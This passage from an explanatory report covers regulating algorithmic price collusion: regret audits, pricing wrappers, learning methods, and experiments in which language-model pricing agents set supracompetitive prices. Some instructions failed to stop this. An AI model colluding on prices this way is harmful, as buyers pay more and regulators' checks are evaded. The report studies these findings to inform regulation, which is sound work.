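| 0.30 and 0.52 (best replacement) | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned seller 1 more than the prices it charged, so its best-in-hindsight regret is slightly negative and an auditor using that measure would pass it. Its swap regret is 0.019, because charging 0.52 would have earned more from the buyers it charged 0.66. Best-in-hindsight regret misses this because the extra profit from recognising low-value buyers outweighed the profit seller 1 gave up by colluding on the rest. By charging two prices, seller 1 revealed that it could tell buyers apart, and swap regret measures whether it used that knowledge well.

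### Why low swap regret leads to competitive prices

Both measures hold rivals' prices at what they actually were, so a seller cannot use the threat of a price war to justify a high price. An auditor of Calvano's programs would ignore the threat that kept their prices at 1.78 and find regret of at least 0.032 in every round, which is the extra profit a program would have earned by cutting its price to 1.62.

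Ignoring rivals' reactions can also lead an auditor to the wrong firm. When seller 2's software copied seller 1's price, both ended up charging about 0.61. Seller 1's regret would be about 0.010, since it would have earned more at 0.51 if seller 2 had kept its price the same. Seller 2's regret would be only 0.002, although its copying had raised the price.

If every seller has low swap regret, their prices come close to a correlated equilibrium. Hartline explains why with an imaginary mediator who picks a past round at random and privately tells each seller the price it charged then. If seller 1 hears 0.60, low swap regret means that no other price would have earned it noticeably more on average across the rounds in which it charged 0.60, so it has no reason to ignore the suggestion. When this holds for every price and every seller, nobody gains by departing from the mediator's suggestions,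 which defines a correlated equilibrium. Prices of 0.60 and 0.66 fail this condition because seller 1 would earn more by charging 0.52. If these two sellers choose from prices spaced 0.05 apart, their most profitable correlated equilibrium is 0.50 and 0.55, the competitive prices.

Sellers may still move their prices together. Hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because they all know when demand is high, and Hartline and colleagues argue that no sensible definition of collusion could cover this.

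A market can also be in equilibrium at a price that is bad for buyers. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, cite a 1971 result by the economist Peter Diamond. If buyers have to spend time or money to find out each price, every seller may charge the monopoly price in a single round, and none would gain by cutting it. An auditor would find no regret in such a market, however many sellers it had.

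### How a rival can exploit the weaker measure

Many standard learning programs keep a running total of what each option would have earned and usually pick the option with the highest total. This achieves low best-in-hindsight regret, but old rounds count as much as new ones, and a rival can exploit this. Hartline illustrates the problem with a 2,000-round game in which a learner chooses among three options and its rival changes behaviour halfway through.

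| Learner's option | Each of rounds 1–1,000 | Each of rounds 1,001–2,000 | Total if chosen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −1 | −900 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner picks A for the first 1,000 rounds and earns a total of 100. After the rival switches, A loses 1 a round, so its total falls to 0 after another 100 rounds. B's total is then −900, so the learner moves to C and stays there for the remaining 900 rounds, although B would now earn it 1 in each. The rival earns 2 in each of those 900 rounds. If it had openly chosen one strategy and let the learner respond, it could have averaged at most 0.

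The learner ends with a total of 0, as good as any single option, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. Its swap regret is 0.45 a round because it would have earned that much more on average by replacing C with B. A program with low swap regret keeps a separate record, for each option it uses, of how the alternatives would have done in those rounds. When it moved to C, it would start a new record, immediately detect that B was doing better, and switch.

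Hartline and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the same thing can happen with prices. In their market, demand never changes and neither seller has special information about buyers. One seller uses a running-total program, and the other steers it so that both charge more than the competitive price in a constant share of rounds and earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium. Both end with low best-in-hindsight regret, so an auditor using that measure would pass them. Two sellers cannot both keep swap regret low at such prices, but prices may stay high if only one does.

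The weaker measure may be good enough in markets with many sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a 2010 result by Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras that when every seller follows a no-regret strategy, the price approaches the competitive level as the number of sellers grows. But competition authorities mostly worry about markets with few sellers.

### What the seller records and the auditor calculates

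When a seller takes part in the audit, its software assigns a probability to every price on a list and draws one at random. The software then logs the price, the probabilities, and how much the seller sold. Hartline and colleagues suggest that cryptography could prove to the regulator that the seller drew its prices this way.

The auditor then has to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices. Suppose 1,000 buyers arrive while seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 charges 0.60 with probability 0.9 and 0.50 with probability 0.1. About 100 buyers see 0.50, and 44 of them buy. The auditor divides those 44 sales by 0.1 to estimate that 440 of the 1,000 buyers would have bought at 0.50. The same method gives 342 sales at 0.60. If each unit costs seller 1 0.10, the estimated profit per buyer is 0.176 at a price of 0.50 and 0.171 at 0.60, so seller 1 has some regret for charging 0.60.

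The probabilities matter because sellers choose prices in response to market conditions. If seller 1 charged 0.50 mostly on quiet days, the plain average of sales at that price would make the price look worse than it is. Dividing each day's sales at 0.50 by the probability that the seller would charge 0.50 that day removes the bias.

The auditor also needs the seller's cost, which it may not know. It can calculate the seller's swap regret at each cost in a plausible range and use the lowest result. However, this allows a colluding seller to pass by appearing to have high costs. The calculation is quick because the regret from any given replacement of one price with another changes linearly with cost. If a vendor supplied the pricing software, the regulator could require the vendor to log the cost that each client entered.

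Finally, the auditor adds a margin for error and passes the seller if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below the target will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is more than twice the target at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail. The margin is wide when the seller has few records or rarely tries some prices, so a competitive seller can fail for lack of evidence. Hartline and colleagues put this burden on the seller because a seller can adapt any good pricing program to produce the evidence by occasionally charging a random price.

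### How much data the audit needs

Hartline gives the number of rounds that is enough, up to a constant factor. With that constant set to 1, it is

n = (k × P / (a × r))² × ln(k / d)

where k is the number of prices on the list, P is the highest price, a is the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, r is the regret target and d is the chance of a wrong result. A round is one offer to one buyer. Suppose the list has ten prices up to 1, the target is 0.05, the failure probability is 0.05 and the seller tries every price at least 2% of the time. Then n is (10 / 0.001)² × ln 200, or about 530 million rounds. If it tries every price at least 10% of the time, n falls to about 21 million. With ten prices, however, that means picking every price at random, and no firm would run its business that way. The 2025 theorem writes out the constants, which raises the two figures to at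 least 1.7 billion and 80 million.

These are upper bounds, which guarantee enough data even if demand shifts in the worst possible way, and a real market may need much less. Hartline and colleagues simulated a million rounds of the two-seller market with simple Q-learning programs, which mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. They estimated seller 1's regret at its true cost to be about 0.012, double their example threshold of 0.006. A million rounds was therefore enough to raise suspicion, but they compared the estimate with the threshold without a margin for error. By their own formula, that margin would have been so wide after a million rounds that no seller could have passed.

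The bound is impractical for apartments. If each of Willow Bridge's 240,000 apartments came up for rent once a year and ten people considered each lease, it would take about 220 years to reach 530 million offers. The records would also mix buildings with different costs, while the audit assumes a fixed cost for each seller. A product page with a million visitors a day would reach 530 million offers in about a year and a half. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales, and they list reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

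Online sellers may need far more than 530 million rounds, because a regret target of 0.05 is too loose for a market like the two-seller one. Seller 1's regret at the collusive price of 0.60 is only 0.006, so seller 1 would easily pass the audit. To fail seller 1 reliably, the regulator would need a target of about 0.003, which would raise the bound to about 150 billion rounds.

The random prices also add regret. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.55 and seller 1 can choose from 0.10, 0.20 and so on up to 1.00. Charging one of these at random earns seller 1 about 0.068 less per buyer than charging 0.50. If it does this for a fifth of its buyers, it loses about 0.014 per buyer on average, more than twice the regret the auditor is trying to detect.

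### Prices a seller never tries

The 2025 version deals with part of this problem by letting sellers leave some prices out. Hartline and colleagues point out that a shop may have good reasons never to charge some prices. It may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, avoid the number 13, or know something about its customers that the regulator does not.

For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the records. Since buyers do not buy more when the price goes up, sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. This gives the highest regret that fits the data, which Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic regret.

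Suppose seller 1 always charges the competitive price of 0.50 and sells to 40% of buyers. The auditor has to assume that 0.60 would also have sold to 40%, for a profit of 0.20 instead of 0.16, so a competitive seller fails the audit. If seller 1 sometimes charges each price from 0.30 to 0.80, the auditor can use its records to check whether another price would have earned more. At 0.80 it sells to only 13% of buyers, so 1.00 could not have earned more than 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.12. At 0.20 it would earn only 0.10 even if everyone bought. Seller 1 can therefore skip 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 1.00, which are among its least profitable prices. If it tries each of the five remaining prices besides 0.50 2% of the time, it gives up about 0.003 per buyer instead of 0.014.

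Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably catch sellers with high regret. Two sellers with identical records may have different true regret if an untried price would have sold differently for each, and the auditor cannot tell them apart.

The 2025 paper also shows how to audit a seller without logged probabilities. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can instead use how often each price appeared over a period of time. Nobody yet has a test for whether a program changes slowly enough.

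### Why the audit judges the record and not the program

A seller's software could flip a coin on the first day and then permanently run either a colluding program or a competing one. If the coin picks the competing program, the seller's records show low regret and it passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin flip. Hartline and colleagues accept this result and call their definition of collusion consequentialist, meaning that it depends on what a seller's prices did, not on what its software might have done.

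They also prove that an auditor working only from records has no alternative. The software's own regret is an average over everything it could have done, including the branch the coin ruled out, but the records contain only one branch. Harrington's proposed ban on programs with certain properties would make the same software illegal from the start, but someone would have to examine the code or test the software to find out.

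The audit is an outcome rule, though it requires software to randomise and keep logs. Hartline and colleagues would treat a failed audit as a per se violation and use the rule of reason only to decide which costs are plausible for the industry. They accept that a seller that prices badly without colluding would also fail, but see little harm in that, because good programs are easy to get and a firm has no obvious business reason to use a bad one.

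### A wrapper that keeps regret low

Chassang and Ortner would build the standard into the software. A seller could use any pricing program, but only inside a second program they call a pricing wrapper. In each round, the pricing program recommends a price, and the wrapper sets the price the seller charges.

The wrapper tracks two kinds of regret for each price p and each level c of the seller's cost:

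regret for not charging p′ = (1/T) × Σ [πₜ(p′) − πₜ(p)]

regret for not following the program = (1/T) × Σ [πₜ(recommended priceₜ) − πₜ(p)]

Here πₜ is profit in round t, and each sum covers only the rounds in which the seller's cost was c and it charged p. Chassang and Ortner point to known methods that push all of these towards zero over time, even though the wrapper must experiment to learn what other prices would have earned. Unlike the audit, the wrapper can handle changing costs, because it sorts rounds by cost.

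If the program recommends 0.60 while seller 2 charges 0.66, the wrapper's experiments will show that 0.52 earns more, and the wrapper will stop following the program's advice. If the program spots busy days well enough that its changing recommendations earn more than any fixed price would at a given cost, the wrapper will follow it most of the time. The regulator does not have to approve, simulate or understand the pricing program. If every seller uses a wrapper, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, so their programs cannot sustain high prices by threatening price wars.

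A legal duty to use a wrapper would be a method rule, since a firm that ran an unwrapped program would break it whatever its prices were. Compliance would also be easier to check than regret, because an inspector could confirm that the wrapper was installed without waiting for millions of sales. But Chassang and Ortner prove their results only for the long run. They leave open how long the wrapper takes to work in a realistic market, and whether it interferes with competitive programs before then.

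The audit and the wrapper both treat a seller as competitive if it maximises today's profit, but some honest sellers do not. A manufacturer whose costs fall as it gains experience may price below the most profitable level to build up sales, and a firm with a long backlog of orders may price above it. Either would show regret without colluding.

### Sellers that use the same AI model

An auditor who examines one seller at a time can also miss coordination that shows up only when sellers are compared. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which software bids for an item and the highest bid wins. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 1/2, so the auctioneer earns less, but each bidder's own bids have the same distribution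 in both cases.

Bidders whose random variations move together have some regret, but in simulations they never had more than independent bidders with the same amount of random variation. A regulator who set the regret target high enough to pass the independent bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues prove only part of this and leave the general claim as a conjecture.

Such coordination could arise by accident if rivals build their software on the same AI model. Xu and colleagues had 60 agents, built from 20 language models, bid in simulated auctions. After they controlled for the information every bidder had, bids were weakly correlated between agents built on the same model (about 0.05) and almost uncorrelated between agents built on different models. They calculate that five coordinated bidders would reduce the auctioneer's revenue by 4.6%, but only at a correlation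 of about 0.5, roughly ten times what they found for agents built on the same model.

An auditor could look for this by comparing sellers' records. But in the data Xu and colleagues collected from real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, ordinary pairs of bidders were already so strongly correlated that only a very high correlation would stand out. Comparing sellers would also break one of Hartline's conditions for a good rule, since a seller could fail because of what a rival's software did.

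## Does the learning method decide the price?

An audit lets sellers run whatever software they like and examines the results. A rule on learning methods must specify in advance which programs it bans, so it needs a feature that reliably leads to high prices and that competitive programs mostly lack. Learning by trial and error seemed to be such a feature after Calvano and colleagues found that their Q-learning programs kept prices high with the threat of price wars. Since then, other economists have built programs that price high without any threats, and programs that learn by trial and error and still compete.

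### Threats or mistakes

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated a market in which threats between sellers are impossible. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, and every buyer chooses the cheaper one, up to a price of 10. The sellers' pricing programs have no memory, so neither can punish a price cut, and they give no weight to future profits, so the prospect of punishment could not deter one. The programs choose from 100 possible prices. The competitive price among these is 2.03 or 2.13, while a monopolist would charge 10.

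Some of the programs corrected only the estimate for the price they had just charged, as Calvano's did. Others also calculated what each of the remaining 99 prices would have earned against the rival's price, and corrected all 100 estimates. Programs that corrected every estimate settled at a price of 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 rounds. Programs that corrected one estimate at a time took up to 4,600 rounds and settled at a median price of 8.34, never below 5.06.

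At 8.34 each seller earns 3.17 a round, which is half the margin. A seller that cut its price to 8.24 would win every buyer and earn 6.24. But if its program tried 8.24 earlier, in rounds when the rival was cheaper, it earned nothing and lowered its estimate of what 8.24 earns. Once that estimate is below 3.17, the program never charges 8.24 again, so it never corrects the estimate. Neither seller's manager has much reason to complain, since each would earn less than 0.07 at the competitive price.

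In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza trace such prices to what they call spontaneous coupling. A program that corrects one estimate at a time learns only about the price it is charging. When two such programs compete, their estimates start to rise and fall together, so each tends to change its price when the other does. The estimate for a high price stays high because the program mostly charges that price when its rival does too. If both programs correct all their estimates at the same speed, this coupling does not form and they settle on the low price.

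In Asker's market, fewer runs ended above the competitive price when there were more sellers. Every run did with two sellers, 71.5% did with three, and 19.9% did with four. The effect was weaker when the products differed, as they do in most shops: 71.9% of runs with four sellers and 60.6% with six still ended above the competitive price. Random experiments, which let a program retest prices it had given up on, also lowered prices only a little. Programming in only the fact that buyers buy less at higher prices worked much better, because the program can then correct any estimate that implies it would have sold less at 8.24 than at 8.34.

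Abada and Lambin (2023) found something similar in software that operates batteries. They suggest that the programs may appear to collude because they explore too little, not because they are too sophisticated, and that a regulator could correct this by intervening while the programs are still learning.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They argue that the result depends on how, and how much, a program explores. In a reply to Asker, they point out that Asker's programs explored mechanically. Each started with estimates above any profit it could earn, so every price it tried earned less than estimated and the program moved on to the next. Calvano's programs tried prices at random, and he and his colleagues maintain that these learned real collusion.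 Asker and colleagues have since tested programs that have a memory and value future profits. Those that corrected every estimate also ended above the competitive price, though well below the others, and punishment explained only part of the gap. The dispute is therefore about how much of the price comes from the learning method and how much from collusion.

#### How much collusion did the programs learn?

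den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that Calvano's programs learned to collude in any dependable way. They kept Calvano's market but allowed only two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the collusive 1.93. A program that remembers the last round then has only 16 possible pricing rules, so den Boer and colleagues could check every pair of rules for an equilibrium, in which neither seller would earn more by changing its rule.

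Only two equilibria involve punishment. In one, both sellers charge the high price until one of them cuts it, and the low price forever after. In the other, known as win-stay, lose-shift, they charge the low price for one round after a cut and then return to the high one. About 41% of the simulated pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% on permanent punishment and 3.6% on always charging the low price. The remaining 53% did not settle on an equilibrium, so at least one program in each pair could have earned more with a different strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time.

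A forced price cut, the test Calvano and colleagues used, can also mislead. Den Boer and colleagues give an example with two unequal pricing rules. If seller 1 is forced to cut its price, both sellers charge 1.47 in the next round and then return to 1.93, which looks like a short price war. But if seller 2 is forced to cut, seller 1 stays at 1.93 for as long as the cut lasts. Seller 2 could therefore earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.338, but its program has not learned this. An auditor who wants to ban programs that punish price cuts would have to force cuts by each seller in turn, and make some of them last more than one round.

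Den Boer and colleagues' objection about time is weaker. Calvano's programs took at least 400,000 rounds to settle, while a seller with their discount factor of 0.95 gets more than 99.9% of its total value from the first 165 rounds. But that discount factor is very low for software that reprices every minute, since at ordinary interest rates its owner would care about profits many millions of rounds ahead. Den Boer and colleagues reply that in their two-price market, collusive equilibria become rarer as the discount factor approaches 1, and eventually vanish.

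Their best evidence concerns a seller's incentive to use Q-learning. They compare it with Exp3, a standard method that chooses prices at random but favours those that have performed better. The figures below are for sellers that reprice daily and show each one's profit as a share of the gap between competitive and collusive profit.

| Seller's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
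| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns more with Exp3. Even the lower figures are well above zero, mainly because most prices on Calvano's list are above the competitive one. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in 2026, argues that sellers would probably need a cartel agreement to all adopt the same Q-learning program at the same time with the same settings. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov's *Collusion by mistake* also found in simulations that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so better software may reduce the problem.

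A ban on Q-learning would thus target a method that firms already have good reason to avoid. Asker's results better support a narrower rule requiring pricing programs to learn from the prices they did not charge as well as the one they did. In the simplest market studied, that change alone lowered prices from 8.34 to 2.13. But to learn this way fully, a program must know its rivals' prices, which some other rules on methods would forbid.

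### A rival that ignores every price

A ban on threats, the version with the most support from Calvano's experiments, would not always prevent high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can come close to the monopoly level even when neither program contains a threat and both are earning good profits.

In the simplest version of their market, two sellers have no costs and buyers choose the cheaper one, paying up to 1, so competition would push the price almost to zero. One seller adopts a learning program with low best-in-hindsight regret, possibly one that would pass Hartline's audit. The other draws each price at random from a fixed distribution regardless of what the learner does, so its prices cannot reward or punish the learner.

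For example, the random seller might charge 1 in about 37% of rounds and otherwise something lower, but never below 0.37. It can spread the lower prices so that the chance of its price being above p is 0.37/p. The learner then faces these choices:

| Learner's price | Chance that the random seller is dearer | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 |
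| 0.99 | 37% | 0.37 |

The learner has no reason to prefer a low price. If the random seller charges 1 slightly more often and its lowest prices slightly less often, the learner's profit peaks at a price just below 1, which the learner's program will find. The learner then sells in the 37% of rounds when the random seller charges 1. The random seller makes the sale in the other 63%, at an average price of 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay 0.74 on average.

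A seller that always charged 0.98 instead of pricing randomly would do well only briefly, because the learner would learn to undercut it and prices would fall. Random pricing keeps the learner's price high enough for both sellers to profit.

The random seller also need not find the best distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if its policy earns it at least as much as random pricing would, prices reach a fixed share of the monopoly price and the learner also profits. The share they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest that it is at least 2/e, or about 0.74, as in the example. If the learner has low swap regret, there is a fixed distribution for which neither seller would gain by changing its program. The main results also hold in a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some of its customers.

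Nobody has shown that real sellers behave like this, and the model assumes that no buyer leaves the market until the price passes 1. The result is still a serious problem for a ban on threats, because both programs would comply with it. A ban on using rivals' prices would also allow the random seller and might prohibit the learner, the only one of the two that is trying to compete. A ban on random prices would stop ordinary price experiments and make the regret audit impossible.

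Auditing the random seller's records would work. Given the prices the learner charged, the random seller could have earned about 0.98 a round by always undercutting slightly, so its regret is about 0.6. Regulating results works better here than regulating programs, but only if the auditor checks both sellers.

### Rules about what a program may know

The strictest of the three possible triggers for rules on shared data and software would be any use of information about rivals, including their advertised prices, which software would then be barred from using. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, give a reason to expect such a rule to backfire.

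They study sellers that estimate demand from past sales, charge the price with the highest estimated revenue for the next round, and add a small random change so that they keep learning. Some sellers include rivals' prices in their estimates and others ignore them. In one simulated market with two sellers, each seller's average sales are

2.5 − (its own price) + 0.4 × (its rival's price).

When sellers have no costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. A pricing program that ignores its rival can reach either one, depending on how the two sellers' prices move together. If both prices rise by 0.10, the program's sales fall by only 0.06, because its rival's increase sends some buyers back. The program attributes the whole change to its own price, so it underestimates how sensitive buyers are to that price and charges more. If the two prices always moved together,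 it would estimate its sales as 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and the best price under that estimate would be 2.08. It would reach 1.56 if the prices moved independently.

In three simulations of 10,000 rounds that differed only by chance, prices ended near the competitive level once, near the collusive level once and in between once. Sellers that ignore rivals can reliably reach the competitive price if they never reduce their random experiments, but they lose revenue by experimenting. Sellers that model their rivals' prices reach it without that loss. When the two types compete, the one that models its rival earns the competitive revenue and the other earns less, so every seller earns more by using rivals' prices, whatever the others do.

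The result counts against any rule that stops pricing software from seeing posted prices, but it does not show that looking at rivals' prices is harmless. Wu and Zeevi's sellers consider only the next round's revenue, so a threat could not influence them as it did Calvano's programs. The sellers also see each other's prices but not each other's sales, so the result gives no reason to relax the RealPage limits on private records.

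#### When programs inform each other by accident

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* uses a theorem by Hartline, Wang and Zhang to claim that learning programs inevitably pick up information from one another. In their terms, a history of prices contains valuable information if a seller earned more by varying its price than it could have earned with any single price. The seller in the audit example met this condition because it recognised low-value buyers. Two learning programs can meet it without any outside knowledge, because each one's prices follow patterns that affect the other's profits, and a program that makes full use of its profit record will exploit those patterns.

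Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that for any program with low swap regret, any opponent that abandons slightly worse options gradually, and any number of rounds, there is a game in which play stays well away from every equilibrium that is free of valuable information. Such equilibria always exist, and a computer that knew all the payoffs could calculate one quickly. They conclude that requiring algorithms to be independent works against competitive prices, and they direct this criticism at laws in California and New York, a bill in Congress and the Justice Department's case against RealPage.

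The theorem supports only a weaker conclusion about markets. It shows that some games, constructed for the proof, have this problem. The paper cites earlier proofs that common learning programs do reach the competitive equilibrium in certain pricing games, and such an equilibrium contains no valuable information. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that switch abruptly from one strategy to another.

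The theorem also applies to little of what the statutes prohibit. California's AB 325 covers pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using them as part of a conspiracy or pressing others to accept their recommendations. New York's S.7882 covers software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents. Both laws concern tools that rivals share, whereas the programs in the theorem are separate and learn only from their own profits. The bill in Congress and the RealPage judgment restrict the use of rivals' private data, but what a seller infers from its own sales is not a rival's data in any ordinary sense.

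The theorem would matter for a law that required sellers' algorithms to set prices independently but left courts to define independence. A court that treated any statistical link between two sellers' prices as a breach could rule against programs that compete well. Legislators can avoid this by prohibiting particular flows of data, as the RealPage judgment does, instead of requiring independence in general.

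### Language models that set prices

A seller that uses a language model to set prices does not choose a learning method in the sense used so far. The model is already trained on a vast range of text, and the seller writes instructions in plain English. The model also does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiment on this question. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes and partly repeats it. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds in Calvano's market. Each saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Neither knew the demand formula or could send messages. The instructions came in two versions, both asking for the highest long-run profit. One ended by stressing that the model should avoid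 anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

Both versions produced prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The profitability version produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced a model's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more, so the reasoning in its notes had affected its prices.

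With a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found the same difference between the two versions but lower prices. Under the profitability version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the version that mentioned undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price. Two sentences of instructions changed prices about as much as the choice of model did, and a rule on how firms train their software would not cover those instructions.

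#### Mixed pairs

Firms in a real market would probably use different models with different instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these one at a time, mostly with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons step by step. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
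|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One large model (32 billion parameters), one small (14 billion) | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
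| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues see support in these results for limits on data sharing and for policies that keep sellers' software diverse. The support for data limits is only indirect, because collusion weakened when one seller knew less than the other, while a legal limit would apply to both. The case for diversity holds for some differences between sellers' software but not others. Mixing a large and a small model barely lowered prices, because the large one led and the small one followed.

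*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, suggests that even the number of sellers is a poor guide to prices. Lee ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning set to its lowest level. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Markets of four Claude models captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four Gemini models 72% and four DeepSeek models 24%. Markets of four GPT models captured none, but their prices still drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

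Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Markets with Gemini, which opened highest, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while markets with Claude, which opened lower and followed its rivals down, were less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling in any market. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the price, its rivals charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. A regulator who targeted the seller that led prices up would therefore be targeting one that gained less than the sellers that followed it.

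These results make it hard to write a method rule for language models. A model's tendency to price high depends on the model, its mix of rivals and its instructions, and companies replace their models often. Wu and Zeevi also cite 2026 work by Cao and Hu showing that when sellers share a model, it can produce supracompetitive prices by linking their pricing, although Xu and colleagues found only weak links between bidders using the same model in their auctions.

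#### Telling a model not to collude

The simplest method rule for language models would require sellers to instruct them not to collude. The evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models chose how much to produce, with 90 runs under each set of rules. A written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

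Garra compared three remedies in the same market. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging each seller its expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions. Adding a third seller that set random prices lowered prices most, to below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. The damages remedy is an outcome rule, so it does not depend on which model or instructions a seller uses. But it is easier to apply in a simulation, where the experimenter can calculate the overcharge, than in a shop.

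### Programs that cannot collude

A method rule could require programs of a type that is known to compete, instead of listing harmful programs. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a large class that would qualify. They call a price dominated if some other price has done better in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding program learns to almost never charge dominated prices. It need not be sophisticated, and it can keep charging prices that merely perform below average.

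Calvano's market shows why this is enough. The highest price on the list was about 1.97. Against a rival charging that much, the best price for a single round is about 1.68, and against any cheaper rival it is lower. So 1.68 does better than every higher price in every round, and both programs stop charging more than that. The best reply to 1.68 is about 1.56, so they then stop charging more than 1.56. The limit falls to about 1.51, then 1.49, and approaches the competitive price of 1.47. The same process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that in any market of this type where the sellers are alike, two such programs end up charging within two steps of the competitive price on the seller's list in almost every round.

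The class includes every program with low swap regret and many common methods without it, and the result still holds if the program remembers past prices. Low best-in-hindsight regret alone does not guarantee low prices. Nisan and Zerah construct programs with that property that reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where buyers must buy from one of the two sellers.

Q-learning falls outside the class because it values future profits, so the prospect of a price war could deter Calvano's programs from cutting prices. Nisan and Zerah regard this exclusion as the main limitation of their result, because "sufficiently clever" programs will look ahead and may collude.

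That suggests requiring pricing software to maximise only the profit from current sales, a more precise method rule than a ban on learning. Three findings support this rule. Domination-avoiding programs, which do not look ahead, cannot collude. Asker's programs reached a price of 2.13 when they ignored the future and corrected every estimate. Keppo's short-sighted language models priced at the competitive level.

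The rule would not be enough alone. Asker's programs that corrected one estimate at a time also ignored the future, and they still charged 8.34. Price matching can raise prices without any learning or looking ahead. The random seller would also pass, unless the regulator required it to drop dominated prices. Each added requirement makes the rule more like a test of how well a program responds to its rivals' prices, which the regret audit measures from sales records.

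With language models, an inspector could at least read the instructions and see which goal the seller had set. But Fish and colleagues changed prices with two closing phrases that didn't change the goal, so reading the goal would not be enough. The rule would also work only if nearly every seller complied. When one of Keppo's two agents was short-sighted and the other patient, prices were still 10% above the competitive level.

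## Can an authority tell a collusive price from a competitive one?

Every outcome rule compares a price with the competitive price, which someone has to estimate. New York's grid operator can estimate it because gas plants burn fuel with a published price and the operator can rerun its own market. An authority that hears complaints about rents or hotel prices usually starts with a price that is high or that rose after sellers bought pricing software, and has to rule out innocent causes.

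### Innocent causes of a high price

Higher costs are the simplest explanation for high prices without collusion. In the two-seller market, the collusive prices of 0.60 and 0.66 would be competitive if the sellers' costs were about 0.26 and 0.38 instead of 0.10 and 0.20. Stronger demand also raises prices. If every buyer valued both products at 0.20 more, the competitive prices would rise from 0.50 and 0.55 to about 0.56 and 0.61 with no change in costs.

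Better forecasts raise some prices and lower others. In the earlier example, separate forecasting software moved rents from $1,600 to $1,800 in the busy neighbourhood and to $1,400 in the quiet one. An investigator who looked only at the busy neighbourhood would see rents rise by $200, even though the landlords were still competing.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) work out how to separate forecasting from coordination. They assume that landlords without software notice changes in demand late, so their rents stay too high in a slump and too low in a boom.

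| If the software... | Users in a slump | Users in a boom | Users with more neighbours on the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
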